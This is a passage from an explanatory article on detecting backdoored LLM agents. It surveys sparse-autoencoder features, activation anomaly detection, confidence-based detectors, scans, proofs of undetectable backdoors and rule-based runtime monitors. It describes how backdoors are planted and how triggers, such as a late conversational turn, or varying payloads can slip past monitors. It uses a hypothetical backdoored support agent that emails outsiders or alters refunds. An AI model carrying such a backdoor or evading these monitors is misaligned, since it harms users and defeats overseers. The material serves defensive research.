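They got better results with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognizable pattern. The researchers gave clean and backdoored versions of a model the same triggered prompts and recorded which features differed most between them. Five features were among the ten that differed most for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these five made a backdoor that changed sentiment labels 96% less successful, although the researchers had not used that backdoor to choose the features.

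Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a small classifier on features from a single backdoor. They report that it detected backdoors that were not in its training data and did better than methods that used the raw activations. This is the most encouraging evidence that a defender could prepare a detector before knowing the trigger. The features carried over less well when an attacker edited the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it. For a sentiment backdoor planted that way, suppressing any one of the five features reduced the attack's success by at most 42%.

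The researchers' example backdoors all have their triggers in a single prompt. Long conversations may require different probes, because activations change as a conversation goes on. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the internal signs of harmful content shift from turn to turn and often don't match those learned from single prompts, but that harmful content becomes easier to separate as the conversation progresses. Although the study concerned attacks by users, not backdoors, a defender looking for late triggers would be wise to train and test probes on long conversations.

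### Profiling activations instead of actions

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, needs only activations from trusted sessions, whereas a probe needs examples of two opposite situations. The method builds a profile of how the model normally produces its outputs and flags outputs that seem to have an unusual internal cause. It could therefore distinguish the forbidden email from a legitimate one even if the tool calls were the same.

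A simple version records the average activation vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers vary together. It scores new activations $h$ by their Mahalanobis distance from the average:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu)}$$

Dividing by the normal variation lets a small change in a very stable number count for more than a large change in a variable one. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so the defender needs a lot of trusted data or a simpler profile.

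In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tested several such detectors on models it had trained to give wrong answers when a particular name appeared in the prompt. The detectors worked on some tasks but not on others. The activation-matching method described earlier, which Haselhorst and colleagues tested, is related. Activation profiles have the same weaknesses as action profiles when the trusted sessions contain the payload or all end before the ninth turn.

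### Unusually steady confidence

A defender without access to activations may still be able to see the probability the model assigned to each token it generated. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that these probabilities are abnormally high and steady when a backdoored model produces a memorized payload. In ordinary text, they drop from time to time, at points where several continuations are plausible.

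The researchers attribute this to how often the payload is repeated in training. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same payload, an attacker who makes three passes through the data trains the model on that payload 3,000 times and on each ordinary example only three times.

ConfGuard stops a reply after ten consecutive tokens with a probability above 99%. This increased running time by 0.4% in the paper's test and required no second model. Across three models and three datasets, it detected an average of 94% to 99.8% of triggered replies and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of harmless ones.

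These rates are for replies of at most 50 tokens. On general chat, the false alarm rate averaged about 5%. If errors were independent across turns, 37% of harmless nine-turn sessions would contain at least one false alarm. Longer replies would give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

All the payloads were fixed strings, including a command that downloads and runs a program. Wrong figures or insecure code that vary with the task would probably lack the run of high-confidence tokens that reveals a fixed string. The altered refund might differ from the correct one by a single token, well short of ten. Lu and colleagues' short answers varied with the user's question, so the model had no single sentence to memorize.

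The result for the forbidden email is harder to predict. The outsider's address is fixed, but it may be shorter than ten tokens. The surrounding tool-call syntax is also highly predictable, which could help the detector reach ten tokens on harmless emails as well. The number of poisoned examples probably matters too. Wen and colleagues needed only 90 for a reliable backdoor, so three passes through the data would expose the model to the payload 270 times instead of 3,000. Wang and colleagues did not test an agent's ordinary tool calls.

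### Can a scan show that a model is clean?

Some tools look for a backdoor before anyone uses the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model repeat poisoned training examples it has memorized, then looks for recurring pieces of text that might be the trigger. It found backdoors in 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. For models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases. A turn-number trigger would probably be harder to reconstruct, since it contains no recurring words.

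Scans also have mathematical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who controls training can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. They studied classifiers, which assign inputs to categories.

One way to backdoor a classifier uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. A tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs has almost no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers differ. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, a standard assumption in cryptography. Someone who can read the classifier's parameters could still notice the code that checks signatures.

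Another construction is undetectable even to someone who can read all the parameters and the training data. It applies to particular training methods that use random numbers, which the attacker chooses so that they look random. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem about high-dimensional lattices.

Together, the proofs rule out a general procedure that can certify any classifier as free of backdoors under these conditions. They don't show that scanning for backdoors is impossible in an LLM trained on ordinary poisoned data. A turn-number trigger needs no secret key, so a tester can set it off by continuing the conversation. The proofs also concern finding a backdoor without the trigger. Once a user supplies the trigger, the payload appears, and a monitor may detect the resulting action even if the attacker hid the backdoor well.

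### Rules that people write

Specification-based detection checks an agent's actions against written rules for what it may do, rather than a profile of what it has done. It raises an alarm when an action breaks the rules, however common that action was in the past. This gives the defender an independent standard, at least for the actions the rules cover. A rule against emailing outsiders would flag the forbidden email even if the suspect model had sent it in every long training session.

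Wagner and Dean (2001), in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis*, derived the specification automatically from a program's source code, which avoids false alarms. This would not work with an LLM's weights, because a specification derived from them would also allow the forbidden email, so someone has to write the rules.

*Specification-based anomaly detection* (Sekar et al., 2002) combines written rules with learning. According to Brömme's summary, it describes network protocols as state machines and adds anomaly detection to stay sensitive to new attacks. A company could similarly write down the sequences of steps its support agent is allowed to take, then learn how often the agent normally follows each one.

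Brömme's 2026 proposal extends this approach to agents. Each rule specifies an event, who may perform it, what must come before it, any deadline and which records count as evidence. The system reports one of four states. An expected event is "observed" if a valid record of it exists, and "unobserved" if no record exists even though the relevant log was working. The state is "violated" if the records show that something broke the rule, and "unknown" if the records aren't enough to tell.

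Suppose the support agent needs a supervisor's approval before it emails anyone other than the customer. If the approval log was offline, it is unknown whether the agent had approval, and the company knows to check the log before it accuses the agent. This could prevent some false alarms, but the proposal is conceptual and untested. Brömme expects false alarms when rules are incomplete, records arrive late or an agent legitimately adapts, and missed detections when harm falls outside the rules or goes unlogged.

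### Why precise rules raise fewer false alarms

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured what written rules achieve on recorded agent runs. They used temporal logic, which can express conditions about earlier events. The rule about approval for outside emails would look like this:

$$\square\, \forall r\; \big(\text{send\_outside}(r) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{approved}(r)\big)$$

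Here $\square$ means "at every point in the trace" and $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point", so every email to an outside recipient $r$ needs an earlier approval for $r$. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, describes TemporalGuard, which applies such rules to conversations by converting each message into true-or-false statements. These rules can therefore cover the dialogue state as well as tool calls.

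The researchers first wrote five general rules, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes something or transfers money. In AgentDojo runs, these rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recorded runs contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky kind of action. In the banking tasks, 79% of harmless runs broke at least one rule because moving money was part of the job.

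A more precise rule flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with the general rule about transfers, it lowered the false alarm rate on banking tasks from 44% to 24% and the detection rate from 79.2% to 70.0%. Those false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the precise rule removed 75 false alarms and added none, so the reduction in false alarms is well established.

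A false alarm rate of 24% is still very high. Many of the remaining alarms could disappear if the agent asked the user to confirm a new recipient, but in AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start. In another benchmark, whose rules require confirmation, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the agent's change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. A company that wants to enforce approval rules therefore has to make the agent ask for confirmation and log it.

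Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested precision on a different safety problem. An agent may read a database record, plan a change and then find that someone else has altered the record in the meantime. Some alterations make the planned change unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, don't matter. The researchers compared three checks on 1,600 harmless alterations:

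| When the check blocks the agent's change | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record has changed | 80% |
| A written safety condition no longer holds | 0% |

All three checks prevented every unsafe change that the written condition was meant to cover. The first two resemble anomaly detectors because they react to any difference, including harmless ones. The written condition raised no false alarms because it tested the facts that made the change safe. But the researchers then added five hazards that the condition did not cover, and it missed all five.

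### What rules cost to write

Precise rules require someone to understand the agent's job and anticipate what could go wrong, and small errors in the rules can be serious. Zheng and colleagues found that, without any check, 41.7% of the proposals from most of their models led to unsafe changes. A complete condition reduced this to zero. Leaving out the requirement for authorization let 8.3% through, and applying the condition to the wrong scope let 15.1% through.

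The rules also depend on recognizing what each tool does. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names, which correctly categorized 47 of 54. The keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a related error raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%. A company with three tools can check their categories by hand, but a general-purpose assistant might connect to hundreds. Every new tool or change in the job may also require new rules.

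Rules about actions are also poor at recognizing harmful text. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, the five general rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, and recognizing these requires judging what the text means.

To save money, a company can use rules to choose which actions an LLM judges. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* proposes a fixed check that selects pending actions for an LLM, which can then block them. Suppose one in three of the support agent's calls is an email, and 2% of emails go to someone other than the ticket's customer. If the rule selects only the emails to other people, the LLM reads 1 call in 150. The LLM would check the forbidden email before the agent sends it,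 but it wouldn't check the altered refund unless the company also wrote a rule for `write_summary`.
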